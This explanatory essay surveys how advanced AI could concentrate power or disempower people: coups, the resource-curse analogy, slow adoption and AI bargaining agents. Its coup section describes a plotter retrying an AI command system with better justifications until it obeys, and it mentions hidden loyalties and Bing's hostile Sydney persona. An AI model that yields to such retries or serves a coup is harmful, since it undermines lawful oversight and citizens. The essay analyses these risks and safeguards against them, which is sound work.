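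The third risk factor is exclusive access to strong capabilities. If many groups had equally good AI, they could keep one another in check. But very few people might have access to the best systems if costs rose, if one developer gained a lead that others couldn't close, or if all development were merged into one government project. A head of state with that access might not need robot soldiers. He could weaken courts, legislatures and opponents one at a time by using better legal, electoral and strategic advice than anyone else had.

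### Whether an AI system would refuse the order

Developers could train AI systems to refuse unlawful orders, perhaps more reliably than frightened conscripts do. Forethought doesn't expect AI to be slavishly loyal to leaders by default, and its first recommendation is that AI systems follow the law and refuse to help anyone break it. However, even a high rate of refusal may not be enough.

Suppose a coup needs 20 unit commanders, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of obeying. The chance that all 20 obey is 0.8^20, or about 1.2 per cent. Now suppose that copies of one AI system command the units, and that the system has only a 5 per cent chance of obeying. If all the copies decide alike, the coup has a 5 per cent chance of going ahead, about four times the chance with human commanders, even though the AI is far more reluctant than any of them. The plotter may also be able to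 try again with a better justification. If each of 20 attempts has an independent 5 per cent chance, the chance that at least one works is 64 per cent. Retrying would be harder with human officers, who would probably report the first request.

Real officers watch one another, so their decisions are not independent either. Still, the example shows why Forethought emphasises variety. If the plotter needed two AI systems from separate developers, each with a 5 per cent chance of obeying and no shared weakness, his chance would fall to 0.25 per cent. Forethought recommends that armies buy AI from several suppliers and that no single person command enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup. Large operations could require several officials to agree. Forethought also suggests remote off-switches that do not rely on the AI's own judgement and, more tentatively, a ban on autonomous weapons firing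 on citizens at home. Under that ban, only human soldiers could use force against a domestic uprising, so a leader would still need their consent.

Other proposals would have developers publish the rules they train their models to follow, let independent teams test whether the models follow them, and have auditors check the models for hidden loyalties. Developers would also need security that their own senior executives could not bypass. They would keep records of use, because a single conversation about lobbying looks harmless, and a plan may be visible only across many of them. They would share powerful capabilities with several independent bodies, and governments would avoid merging all development into one project unless other dangers required it.

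A rule that AI must obey the law gives little guidance in a constitutional crisis, when two authorities each claim the law is on their side. Forethought considers three ways to settle such cases and finds a danger in each. An AI trained to follow the intentions of the people who wrote its rules would give those people enormous power. An AI that deferred to an official committee could allow the committee to take over the country. For example, soldiers today would probably ignore a supreme court that claimed the right to govern, but an AI trained to defer to the court might obey it. An AI that interpreted the rules for itself could accept a clever loophole. Forethought recommends testing systems on as many strange cases as possible before anyone relies on them.

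Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, describes how a government could misuse an AI even when it applies the rules as written. A government that wants to turn a regulator against its opponents must now persuade many officials to read the rules selectively and to give matching reasons. Some will refuse, and others may talk to journalists. If a well-meaning earlier government has had a language model review the agency's decisions, the new government can submit a case, read the objections and revise the case until it passes. In Peterson's formal model, institutions adopt the system before they know whether the next government will be democratic. In this model, once blatant abuse no longer benefits the government, making reviews more standardised and easier to audit can increase the danger, because it helps insiders learn exactly where the limits are. Peterson wants governments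 to restrict how freely insiders can probe the system, but doesn't advise giving up audits.

A leader might also remove the safeguards. Forethought accepts this, but argues that removing some of them would require other people's agreement, and that many leaders would try to seize power only if they had an easy chance. Its example is a supplier's contract, which a government can't rewrite by itself. The government can still end the contract, as Anthropic found in its dispute with the US Department of Defense.

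### How people could lose influence without a coup

None of those safeguards would stop gradual disempowerment, which Kulveit and colleagues trace through the economy, culture and the state in turn.

The economy serves people today largely because people both do the work and buy what it produces. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of national output, and pay for work has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century. People can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want an income, and they can pay for it because somebody wants their work. If AI does most of the work, most of the money will stop going to workers, and producers will have less reason to make what workers want.

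Each employer could help bring this about while acting reasonably. Suppose 1,000 equal firms each pay their staff $70 million a year, and the staff spend their wages evenly across all the firms. A firm that replaces its staff with AI costing $20 million saves $50 million and loses only the $70,000 that its workers used to spend there. If all 1,000 do the same, each loses $70 million in sales to workers. The firms may well find new customers among owners, governments and AI suppliers, and they will then produce what those customers want.

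Kulveit and colleagues add that firms can copy an AI system but not an experienced employee, and that employment carries taxes and legal duties that AI doesn't. People also stop training for work they expect AI to take over, which makes it more likely that AI will. Earlier machines mostly took over narrow tasks and left the decisions to people. A calculator, for example, does the arithmetic after someone decides what to calculate. The argument depends on AI eventually doing both the tasks and the deciding. People might still live comfortably on investments or state payments while having little say in what the economy produces. In a worse case, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Rising wages wouldn't prove that workers are safe, because in Kulveit and colleagues' simple model, wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

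Kulveit and colleagues compare culture, meaning beliefs, customs and art, to living things that need human hosts. A movement that ruined its followers tended to die out when their communities failed, which limited the harm, though only weakly. If AI systems write, select and increasingly consume what circulates, a harmful idea could spread without needing many healthy human followers. Their early example is Sydney, a volatile, occasionally hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted in 2023. Users posted the conversations online, the posts became training data for later models, and models from other companies would adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. The example gives the argument only limited support, because the conversations spread through people who found them interesting.

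The state matters most to the argument because people often expect it to correct problems in the economy and culture. Kulveit and colleagues note that the state relies on citizens to pay taxes, staff the police and army, and write and apply the law. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies can worry less about whether citizens prosper. Automated security forces have no family ties to protesters that might make them hold back. Laws drafted and interpreted by AI could become so complicated that citizens need AI to understand them. Elections might continue, with politicians relying on AI for advice on what to propose and even on what the law is.

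Voters could respond by taxing AI heavily and sharing out the money. Kulveit and colleagues don't dismiss this, but point out that it moves the problem from the economy to the state, because citizens who used to fund the government through their taxes would now depend on it for their income. Asking the state to protect people from manipulative AI content would give it more control over what they read. Giving voters more direct control of the state would help less if AI had already shaped their opinions. The economy, the state and culture can also influence one another in harmful ways as easily as in useful ones. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to sway governments and public attitudes.

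This is why making each AI faithful to its owner would not be enough. In the example of the 1,000 firms, every AI system could do exactly what its firm wanted. A ministry's AI could process claims correctly, and a party's AI could win votes honestly. The loss would come from the owners' combined actions. Faithful AI might even help people see the problem and bargain over it, and the proposals by Kulveit and colleagues include AI delegates that argue for people's interests.

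They also propose measuring AI's share of national output, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing income from AI. They expect such restrictions to be mostly stopgaps, since a country that gives up the benefits of AI may fall behind countries that don't. They write that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. This version of the argument therefore has a less definite remedy than Forethought's. It is also harder to test, because no single event would show that disempowerment had happened.

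### The comparison with oil

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) concentrates on money. Countries rich in oil or minerals often have slower growth and more poverty than countries with many industries, a pattern economists call the resource curse. This is partly because a government with oil gains little from educating people whose work it doesn't need to tax. Drago and Laine expect AI that can replace most labour to similarly leave governments and companies with little reason to invest in people. In the selectorate formula, R would grow while the part that depends on citizens' work shrank.

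Drago and Laine offer a rough way to tell whether this is happening. *The Intelligence Curse* reports that taxes on companies made up 11.5 per cent of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2022. Norway gets about 30 per cent of its revenue from oil and Saudi Arabia about 75 per cent. Drago and Laine would see a sign of the curse if other governments came to rely as heavily on taxes from AI companies and the firms that use AI as these two countries do on oil.

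Some people reply that certain jobs are safe because customers will always want a human to do them. Parents, for instance, may insist on human teachers. Drago and Laine answer that the teachers' problem would be funding, because a state that no longer earns anything from educated workers has less reason to pay for schools, even if parents want human teachers.

They think AI could be worse than oil because oil runs out, which gives governments a reason to develop other industries, and people have to get it out of the ground. But oil is profitable for a state partly because few others can sell it. If several developers sell similar AI and keep cutting their prices, buyers will get much of the gain, leaving less profit to fund a government. The comparison therefore works best if a few companies or states control the AI, or the chips and power stations it needs.

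A reader who commented on *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways for the contrast to show that good institutions prevent the curse. The same reader doubted that a handful of actors would keep stable control of equally advanced AI. Drago and Laine do not treat the outcome as inevitable. As a remedy, *The Intelligence Curse* proposes averting AI catastrophes without centralising control, spreading AI that helps people work instead of replacing them, and bringing institutions closer to ordinary citizens.

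### Whether people can keep their rights without being needed

Many people already have rights that do not depend on their usefulness. Pensioners produce little that a government can tax, yet they vote, own houses and win cases in court. Selectorate theory supports this objection. In a democracy the electoral rules determine W, so a president who replaces 50,000 soldiers with machines still needs as many votes as before. The calculation with 200 technicians applies only to a leader who can ignore the vote.

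Pensioners are an imperfect example because they have working children and most workers expect to grow old. A better test would be a country where hardly anybody was needed. Norway partly fits. It was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it shared out much of the benefit. Drago and Laine accept that Norway escaped the resource curse through good government, and think democracy is probably necessary for escaping the AI version, but they doubt that many countries could do as well. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* goes further, arguing that elected representatives will not withstand the pressure and proposing standing assemblies of citizens chosen by lot.

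People still disagree about how long voting rights, property and courts would last if leaders gained by weakening them. All three need enforcing. If a president loses an election and refuses to leave, the result depends on whether the guards obey the court or the president. If the guards are automated, it depends on how someone trained them. People who owned shares in AI companies could live well without working, but they would rely on the state to protect their ownership. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to industrial entrepreneurs despite starting from a strong position. The example is a fair warning that owners can lose influence, but that is much less serious than being unable to buy food.

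Leaders may also care about people, and selectorate theory allows for this. The ruler who pays 10 per cent of her revenue to her technicians can spend the rest on hospitals if she wants to. Oman and Equatorial Guinea, for example, had similar oil incomes but treated their populations very differently. So a ruler who no longer needs anyone is freer to be either generous or cruel. Drago and Laine answer that people would then be living on charity, which she or her successor could withdraw. Kulveit and colleagues also expect competition to discourage generosity, since a firm or state that keeps people on out of kindness may fall behind rivals that do not.

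Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment more broadly, arguing that they describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. They include feedback that speeds the slide but omit feedback that would slow it, such as protest, new political movements and changes in what people think AI is for. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened, just as customers can bring down a sound bank by believing that it will fail. Serious conflict over AI could therefore begin well before AI can replace most workers, and could change how societies adopt it. In Gultasli's interview *Assoc. Prof. Anastasopoulos*, Anastasopoulos adds that AI threatens highly skilled work this time, which may widen the backlash against elites, and that mistakes by an authoritarian government's AI can provoke resistance.

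Jedlička is right that Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate how strong the opposition would be, but they do discuss taxes, regulation and more democracy, and give reasons why each might fall short. They also ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that companies which profit from AI would use the money to influence politics and opinion, and that states could use AI to make organising harder. Drago and Laine accept that the threat of revolt has pushed some autocrats to build welfare states, but expect AI surveillance and autonomous drones to make that threat much less credible.

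A ruler with few human supporters could still be vulnerable. The forum post *On selectorate theory and the narrowing window* points out that AI systems need centralised infrastructure that is open to attack, so concentrated power may also be fragile. Anyone who could shut down the data centres would have some of the power over the ruler that soldiers have now.

Writers who take the danger seriously differ on how likely it is. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) considers it an unlikely but very bad outcome for the economy to become so concentrated that it breaks democratic institutions. Carvalho thinks AI might instead bring abundance and unprecedented freedom. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) reviewed explanations of why democracies arose and lasted, and concluded that large-scale automation of labour and rising inequality threaten democracies most.

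If they are right about the mechanism, the opposition that Jedlička expects would achieve most by coming early, while rulers and owners still need the cooperation of the people opposing them. A general strike is a much stronger threat when firms need half their staff than when they need almost none. Soldiers can insist on a rule against using automated weapons inside the country while the army still depends on soldiers.

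## The view that slow adoption and existing institutions will limit the change

Soldiers, officials and workers can bargain only while somebody still needs them, so how long they keep that power depends on how fast organisations can learn to do without them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect changes on that scale to take decades. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything, but only as people learned to use them, rebuilt workplaces around them and passed laws about them. A technology can be "normal" in this sense and still have large effects. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will keep getting more capable, but they argue that better models will not remove the obstacles outside the laboratory.

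### From a new method to reorganised work

In their account, a new AI method changes the economy only after going through four stages, each with a limit on how fast it can happen. Programming is the field furthest along.

| Stage | In programming | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Language models that can write code | The cost of computing, and researchers crowding around popular ideas |
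| Products | Coding agents | Costly mistakes outside the laboratory, and know-how that nobody has written down |
| Early adoption | Engineers learning what to hand over | Habits and skills |
| Adaptation | Perhaps separate software for every team | Company structure, training and law |

The last example is speculation from Narayanan's conference talk *What will be left for us to work on* (2026), which appeared in his and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. He thinks adaptation takes decades and has not really begun, even in programming.

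The product stage is slow wherever mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, since losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of driving, collecting data and driving better, but this took more than two decades because developers could not safely put early versions on every road.

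Buyers have reasons for caution too. Epic, a hospital software company, had a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet spotted it. Narayanan and Kapoor surveyed about 50 systems that predict individuals' behavior, for purposes such as insurance and criminal justice, and found that most still used decades-old statistical methods.

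Early adoption looks fast or slow depending on the measure. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it was used in only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. In the same research, the estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 per cent, which implies that people were about a quarter more productive while using it.

The electrification of factories is this view's model for how organizations will adapt to AI. Factory owners first replaced steam engines with electric motors and gained little. The large gains came about forty years after the first power stations, once owners had given each machine its own motor, arranged the machines in the order of the work, and changed how they hired and trained workers.

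Speeding up one part of a job also leaves the other parts as slow as before. Narayanan divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering something the engineer can answer for. He puts the writing at perhaps a third of the work. If AI makes a share p of a job s times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole job speeds up by

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

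If writing is a third of the job (p) and becomes ten times faster (s), engineers get through 1.43 times as much work. Even if the writing took no time, they would get through only 1.5 times as much. The argument depends heavily on p. If agents also learn to draw up specifications and test the results, so that p reaches 0.9, the same tenfold gain makes the whole job more than five times faster. Narayanan expects p to stay low, because engineers spend the time they save on deciding and checking.

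### Why they expect people to stay in control

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable AI systems from gaining power than rely on giving them the right aims. Many writers on AI risk concentrate on aims because they assume that a capable enough system will gain power whatever people do. The methods Narayanan and Kapoor propose come mostly from ordinary engineering. Auditors test a system before and after its release, circuit breakers stop it when it passes a set threshold, and the principle of least privilege limits its access to what its task requires. They don't want a person to approve every decision, because that person soon approves everything without looking, or a competitor that skips the check wins. They expect more and more jobs to consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking the results, much as factory workers came to run machines.

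Narayanan and Kapoor also expect companies to want this control for commercial reasons. Waymo was cautious and came out ahead of other developers of self-driving cars. Cruise took more risks and lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They believe that Waymo's safety contributed to its success, though three companies are weak evidence. Their counterexample is social media, where companies had little commercial reason to make their recommendation systems safe because it is hard to prove that a feed caused a particular harm, while a crash is easy to trace to a car.

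Narayanan and Kapoor use "power" to mean the ability to modify one's environment, which is closer to capacity than to power over people. Their argument is about whether people will control AI, and it offers much less reassurance about what those people will do with it. They list mass surveillance, concentration of power and support for authoritarian rule among the risks of normal AI, and say that these matter far more than the catastrophic risks if their view is right. A police chief could meet all their requirements for control by auditing his surveillance system, limiting its access and keeping the ability to switch it off at any time, and still use it for mass surveillance.

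### What electricity did for armies

Narayanan and Kapoor leave out military AI, which they think needs its own analysis. Ding and Dafoe make a related argument about armies in *Engines of Power* (2021), using electricity as their case.

This view starts from the economists' idea of a general-purpose technology, which keeps improving, has many different uses in many places, and brings most of its benefits through changes in the technologies around it. Electricity and the computer meet all three conditions. Screws do not, because they are used almost everywhere but only to fasten things together. Aircraft engines improved for decades and changed war, but they also fall short because they have few uses.

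Ding and Dafoe argue that a technology like electricity changes military power in many ways, after a long delay, and partly indirectly. Armies used electricity for wireless telegraphy, searchlights, submarine propulsion and aiming guns, so no single weapon accounts for its importance. The electric dynamo dates from 1871 and the steam turbine generator from 1884, but electricity first played a notable part in a major war in 1914–18, and armies were still finding uses for it in the 1920s and 1930s. Electricity also made factories more productive, which let a country make more weapons of every kind.

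An army therefore gains most if it can draw on civilian engineers, manufacturers and power networks. Ding and Dafoe call this the industrial dependency hypothesis, and illustrate it with Russia. The Russian military pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but it could not later exploit electricity as fully as Britain did. Russia took until 1930 to produce as much electricity per person as Britain had in 1910. Ding and Dafoe also examine how well Russia kept up with Britain in submarines, a much narrower technology, to separate the effect of its weak electrical industry from that of its other weaknesses.

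If AI follows this pattern, the first country to field an autonomous weapon may not gain the most. Countries with many people who can adapt AI to supply, repair, communications and manufacturing would gain more, after years of reorganisation. Ding and Dafoe expect latecomers with weak industry to stay behind, whereas some scholars had expected general-purpose technologies to narrow the gap between armies because private companies develop them and sell them widely.

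Unlike electricity, however, AI could help train the people needed to use it. If it does much of the engineering that an army would otherwise need people for, a broad base of skills may matter less than it did for Russia. The study also measures success by how well an army turns resources into fighting power, but a ruler may need a much less capable force to keep control at home. Machines able to defend a palace against unarmed crowds might be available long before any that could win a war.

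### Institutions that respond

If institutions did nothing with the extra time, slow adoption would only postpone the loss of human influence. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi object to forecasts that treat institutions as passive. In an extract published by beSpacific as *AI as Social Technology* (2026), they compare the AI in such forecasts to the alchemists' universal solvent, because it is supposed to dissolve every human institution and leave only progress. Institutions change as their tools change. For example, a court that receives thousands of AI-written claims can raise its fees, shorten its forms or penalise lawyers who file nonsense, and each response affects which AI products lawyers buy next.

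Jedlička's complaint that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out opposition is based on this two-way influence. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which a technology opens a door that people may or may not go through. People with money can also pay others to develop the technologies they want, as governments have done with weapons research.

That example also shows a weakness in the argument. After the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, the American government and its suppliers formed lasting ties that directed more science towards military ends. Society shaped technology, but in the direction that the most powerful institutions wanted. Jedlička describes his historical analogies as mainly heuristic, and they can't show how often resistance has stopped a strong state from getting something it was determined to have. They are some evidence against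 a smooth slide into powerlessness, but they don't show that a good outcome is more likely.

Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, is more confident that institutions will cope, at least with AI's typical effects, though the paper allows for rare catastrophes. It argues that societies eventually learned to govern every earlier disruption, and proposes five tests of whether AI will be different:

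- Can simple trends still predict how well AI systems perform?
- Do the systems improve themselves without human oversight?
- Do audits and incident reports reduce harm?
- Do computing power, energy and data still limit what AI can do?
- Do labour markets, schools and the law adapt within years, or does AI overwhelm them within months?

The questions are sensible, but none has a threshold for judging the answer, so it is unclear, for instance, what to conclude if courts adapt in three years and schools in fifteen. The historical claim is even weaker. Makrehchi counts the exchange of people, crops and diseases that followed Columbus's voyages as a disruption that was absorbed. States and markets did absorb it, but in much of the Americas they were the conquerors' states and markets. A shock can destroy the institutions a particular people relied on even if institutions in general survive it.

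### How the predictions look in late 2026

Programming is a hard test of this view, because engineers adopted coding agents exceptionally fast and faced few regulations. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, argue that there is now enough evidence to reject the idea that AI causes mass layoffs once it becomes capable enough. Some companies have blamed AI when they dismissed engineers, but Narayanan and Kapoor found that the company was short of money in every case they examined. The writer Derek Thompson, who thinks AI is much more dangerous than they do, agrees with them about jobs. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) summarises his evidence that economic growth is ordinary, unemployment is below 5 per cent, and employment and pay are rising even in some jobs that had looked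 vulnerable.

Their prediction that unreliability would hold back automation has also been fairly accurate. An agent that succeeds 70 per cent of the time might always complete the same 70 per cent of tasks, and an employer could safely give it those. Or it might fail unpredictably at any task three times in ten, and it would then complete ten in a row only about 3 per cent of the time. Narayanan's team at Princeton measured this kind of consistency, and whether agents handle small changes, detect their own failures, and fail in ways that people can repair. Accuracy rose steeply among models released over about 24 months, but Narayanan reported in July 2026 that reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points.

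Regulated work has changed more slowly. AI as Normal Technology pointed out in September 2025 that most American doctors said they used AI, but that this included transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11 per cent in 2023 to 12 per cent in 2024. Both figures predate the surge in coding agents, so they are a poor guide to hospitals now. More recent support comes from radiology, where the number of radiologists has grown even though they have adopted AI enthusiastically.

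Other parts of the view have held up less well. In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI's effect on real software engineering seemed modest and that unreliability was a major barrier to useful agents. About a year later, they themselves wrote that engineers were adopting those agents exceptionally fast. Turning methods into products took less time than the history of self-driving cars had suggested, perhaps because engineers can test code before anyone depends on it.

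A limit on adoption can also disappear suddenly. ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, had been available for almost a year, but fewer than 1 per cent of users used them on any given day. Use rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose the right kind of model automatically. Much of the obstacle had been that users had to choose the model from a menu, although the low figure had looked like evidence that people change their habits slowly.

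The 2025 essay named translators among the few occupations that had already lost many jobs to AI, but in 2026 Narayanan used them as a striking example of stable employment. Translators can't serve as evidence for both claims without figures that separate staff from freelancers and pay from headcount.

Critics have also asked Narayanan and Kapoor what the world would look like in 2027, and they answered in 2025 that it would be pretty much like the world in 2025. With 2027 only weeks away, that answer describes the employment figures reasonably well but AI's capabilities badly. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that they never predicted a halt in capabilities. But their main claim is that adaptation takes decades, which no evidence from 2026 could confirm. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence gradually, so a slow start fits their account too. The two sides disagree about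 whether people will keep finding work that AI can't do once it has taken over their current work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to, because whatever AI automates becomes cheap, and human effort moves to what remains scarce.

Employment is also an incomplete measure of power. Narayanan observes that AI has made lawsuits much easier to file, which helps lawyers looking for work. But the difficulty of suing also limited how often people did it. A landlord who can now cheaply sue every tenant who complains has gained power over them, even though nobody has lost a job.

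### An actor that moves early and alone

Slow adoption on average is little protection against fast adoption by a single powerful institution. Suppose a country has 50 million workers and its security agency employs 10,000 of them. If the agency handed all its work to AI while everyone else carried on as before, AI's share of the country's work would rise by 0.02 percentage points. National surveys would not detect that change, even though it might matter to every citizen.

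Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this objection. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they write that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. They also think that determined rivals, especially states, can match the best AI systems within months. Their argument therefore relies on the steps that come after the AI has given its answer. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon still has to obtain materials and specialised equipment, and acquire practical skills that are hard to learn from text. Governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials whether or not AI helped the buyer. In computer security, defenders can search their own systems with the same tools as attackers, and with better access.

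They call this approach resilience and admit that it needs competent government. Schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, and the American government has been slow to pay for improvements or coordinate them. Institutions may fail to respond in time even when they are able to.

The same reply applies to an actor seeking power over others. A firm or ruler that adopts AI early still needs chips, electricity and spare parts, which come through long supply chains. It also needs personal records and legal authority, and the need for these led Shevlane and Dafoe to doubt that spreading AI would spread power.

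The argument that adoption will be slow is weakest for governments, because they already have the records and the authority. An agency that wants to read a million people's messages can rent a model, use it on files it already keeps, and start with a small staff, which takes less reorganization than redesigning a factory.

It may also escape the limit that held back the sepsis tool. Hospitals adopt such tools slowly because a missed case can kill a patient and a doctor may be held responsible. Where the people harmed by a system's mistakes can't sue, vote or complain, its owner has much less reason to wait until it works well. The safety-related speed limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe are strongest in hospitals, airlines and courts that answer to the public, and could be almost absent in a secret police force.

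The lone adopter could also be an AI company. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts the normal-technology view with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a company develops superhuman AI in relative isolation. Narayanan answers that much of the knowledge such a company would need can only come from outside it. A new medicine, for example, may need trials on thousands of people over 10 to 15 years, however capable its designer. He says the framework holds "unless and until" something like AI that improves itself makes the future unlike the past.

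Writing better software or finding a rival's weak points depends far less on the outside world than testing a medicine does. For those purposes, an early adopter's main obstacle is the people whose agreement it still needs, such as a judge who must approve an order for someone's messages or a supplier who can cancel a contract. An agency with a compliant court and its own copy of an open-weight model needs the agreement of very few other people.

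## The view that widely available AI strengthens weaker parties

The most hopeful of the four views starts from the fact that an open-weight model that a security agency can run is equally available to the people the agency watches. Large organisations have long employed lawyers, translators, analysts, negotiators and programmers, while most people have gone without them. If AI supplies these skills cheaply to everyone, a tenant who could never afford an hour with a lawyer gains far more than a company that already has forty.

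Suppose a tenant's lease is in her second language and her landlord wants to keep the deposit. A model can translate the lease, explain which clauses the law overrides, draft a reply and suggest an opening offer. She may still lose, but the price of advice no longer protects the landlord from claims like hers as much as it used to.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that is building speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, under a licence that leaves the recordings with the communities that gave them. It also describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose sick cassava plants by pointing a phone at a leaf, even where there is no signal. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, campaigns for open models and so picks cases that support them. The farmers have gained capacity but no obvious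 power over anyone. The broadcaster has gained capacity and also become less dependent on technology companies, because it no longer has to wait for one to take an interest in the language.

### Why 1,000 neighbours put up with a noisy factory

People often put up with a harm that they could afford to end together. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining cost nothing, a polluter and its neighbours could settle the matter privately, on terms that left both sides better off. In practice, somebody has to find everyone affected, negotiate terms and enforce the agreement. Economists call the costs of doing this transaction costs.

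Suppose a factory's noise costs each of 1,000 residents $50, and the factory could stop it for $20,000. The law permits the noise, so the residents would have to pay for the work. Bargaining through meetings and a lawyer costs $60 per resident, compared with $1 per resident using an AI agent.

| | By hand | By AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Residents' loss from the noise | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Cost of stopping it | $20,000 | $20,000 |
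| Cost of bargaining | $60,000 | $1,000 |
| Residents' gain from a deal | −$30,000 | $29,000 |

If N residents each lose L, and the remedy costs F, a deal is worth making only when the cost of bargaining per head, c, is low enough:

c < L − F/N

Here, the deal is worth attempting only if bargaining costs less than $30. An agent that cost $31 would roughly halve the price of bargaining without making the deal worthwhile, but lowering the agent's price to $29 would make the deal possible for the first time.

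The residents are still worse off than people with a legal right to quiet. Each pays $21, even if the factory asks only for the cost of the work. Since each would pay up to $49 to avoid the noise, the factory could hold out for most of the $29,000. If the residents had a legal right to quiet, the factory would have to spend the $20,000 itself, and nobody would need an agent.

In *AI at Your Side*, Galiani makes a similar point with Coase's example of cattle that stray onto a neighbour's crops. Reducing the herd from five to three would save $150 overall, but reaching a deal costs $200. If the rancher is liable for the damage, he reduces the herd without a deal, but if he isn't, the herd stays at five because a deal would cost more than it saves. When bargaining is cheap, the rights each side starts with have less effect on the size of the herd, but they still determine who pays.

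Even when bargaining is easy, each resident also has a reason to let the others pay. A resident who stays out saves $21 and still gets the quiet, while her neighbours each pay two cents more. An agent that served her faithfully would point this out. If about 600 residents stayed out as a result, the rest would have to pay more than the noise costs them, and the deal would collapse. A contract that binds nobody until nearly everyone has signed would help, but it would also let a few people block the deal by refusing.

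### An agent for everyone

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, imagines this kind of bargaining throughout daily life. Each person would have an agent that learned their preferences and negotiated with other people's agents. If a parent had a child with asthma, their agent would charge diesel lorries a high price to enter their street, and a lorry's agent would either pay or choose another route. The price would drop to zero for a neighbour in labour on her way to hospital. If a factory proposed to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition almost instantly and name a collective price.

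Krier proposes two remedies for people who hold out for absurd sums. Homeowners facing a developer could join a club in which each privately enters the least she would accept, and software turns the entries into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. Krier says honesty would then be the best policy, because everyone receives the same price and overstating risks losing the deal. But an owner can sometimes gain by exaggerating. Suppose 99 owners would accept $1,000 each and one would accept no less than $5,000. If all 100 must agree to a common price, that price is $5,000. If the last owner claims $6,000 and the developer can still afford it, she gains $1,000. Krier also proposes taxing the price each owner claims, so that someone who says her consent is worth $10 million pays tax on $10 million. This would discourage exaggeration, but somebody would need the authority to collect the tax, so the club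 would no longer be purely voluntary.

Krier still gives the state a large role. It would define the starting rights, enforce contracts and ban what nobody should be able to buy, such as the means to make a pathogen. To stop the rich from buying everything, Krier suggests publicly funding agents for people who can't afford them, and deciding questions such as a neighbourhood's character by equal votes instead of prices. He also concedes that a poor farmer might sell a right cheaply because he needs the money now. The state is harder to hold to its promises, since no outside court will stop it from breaking them. Krier hopes that public records and automated audits would make breaking them politically damaging, but a government that wanted to do so could also switch off the audits.

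Commenters on the essay at the Cosmos Institute raised other problems. One thought decentralised contracts would favour whoever had the better agents, probably the rich. Another observed that suppliers may not find haggling with each customer worth the computing power. A third pointed out that some friction is useful because it conveys information. For example, a tailored job application used to suggest that the applicant really wanted the job, but now anyone can send hundreds. A fourth said that much of this pricing is already possible and that people hate it.

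It also matters who controls the marketplace. According to *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economic study of such agents, their effects depend heavily on whether they work within one platform or across several. A shopper whose agent can buy from only one retailer can't credibly threaten to go elsewhere.

Krier follows the economist Friedrich Hayek in arguing that central planners fail because they can't know what individuals know about their own circumstances. Agents would turn that private knowledge into prices that machines can read. But a government with access to the agents' records would then have much of the knowledge that Hayek said planners lacked, along with a detailed profile of every citizen. Krier proposes encryption methods that reveal a preference without revealing whose it is, so protection from surveillance would depend on how well those methods work.

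### Deliberation among thousands

Voting on a neighbourhood's future works better if people have heard one another first. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI could let far more people take part in such discussions. Citizens' assemblies usually have 50 to 200 members, and even well-funded deliberative polls rarely exceed a few hundred, because they need trained facilitators, venues and payments to participants. Language models can group, summarise and translate thousands of contributions, look for agreement and suggest more civil wording. They can also help people who lack the expected vocabulary. Sharoff, in Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues' *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), discusses using AI to help citizens turn everyday experience into arguments recognised in public debate, and warns that AI can also introduce bias and false information.

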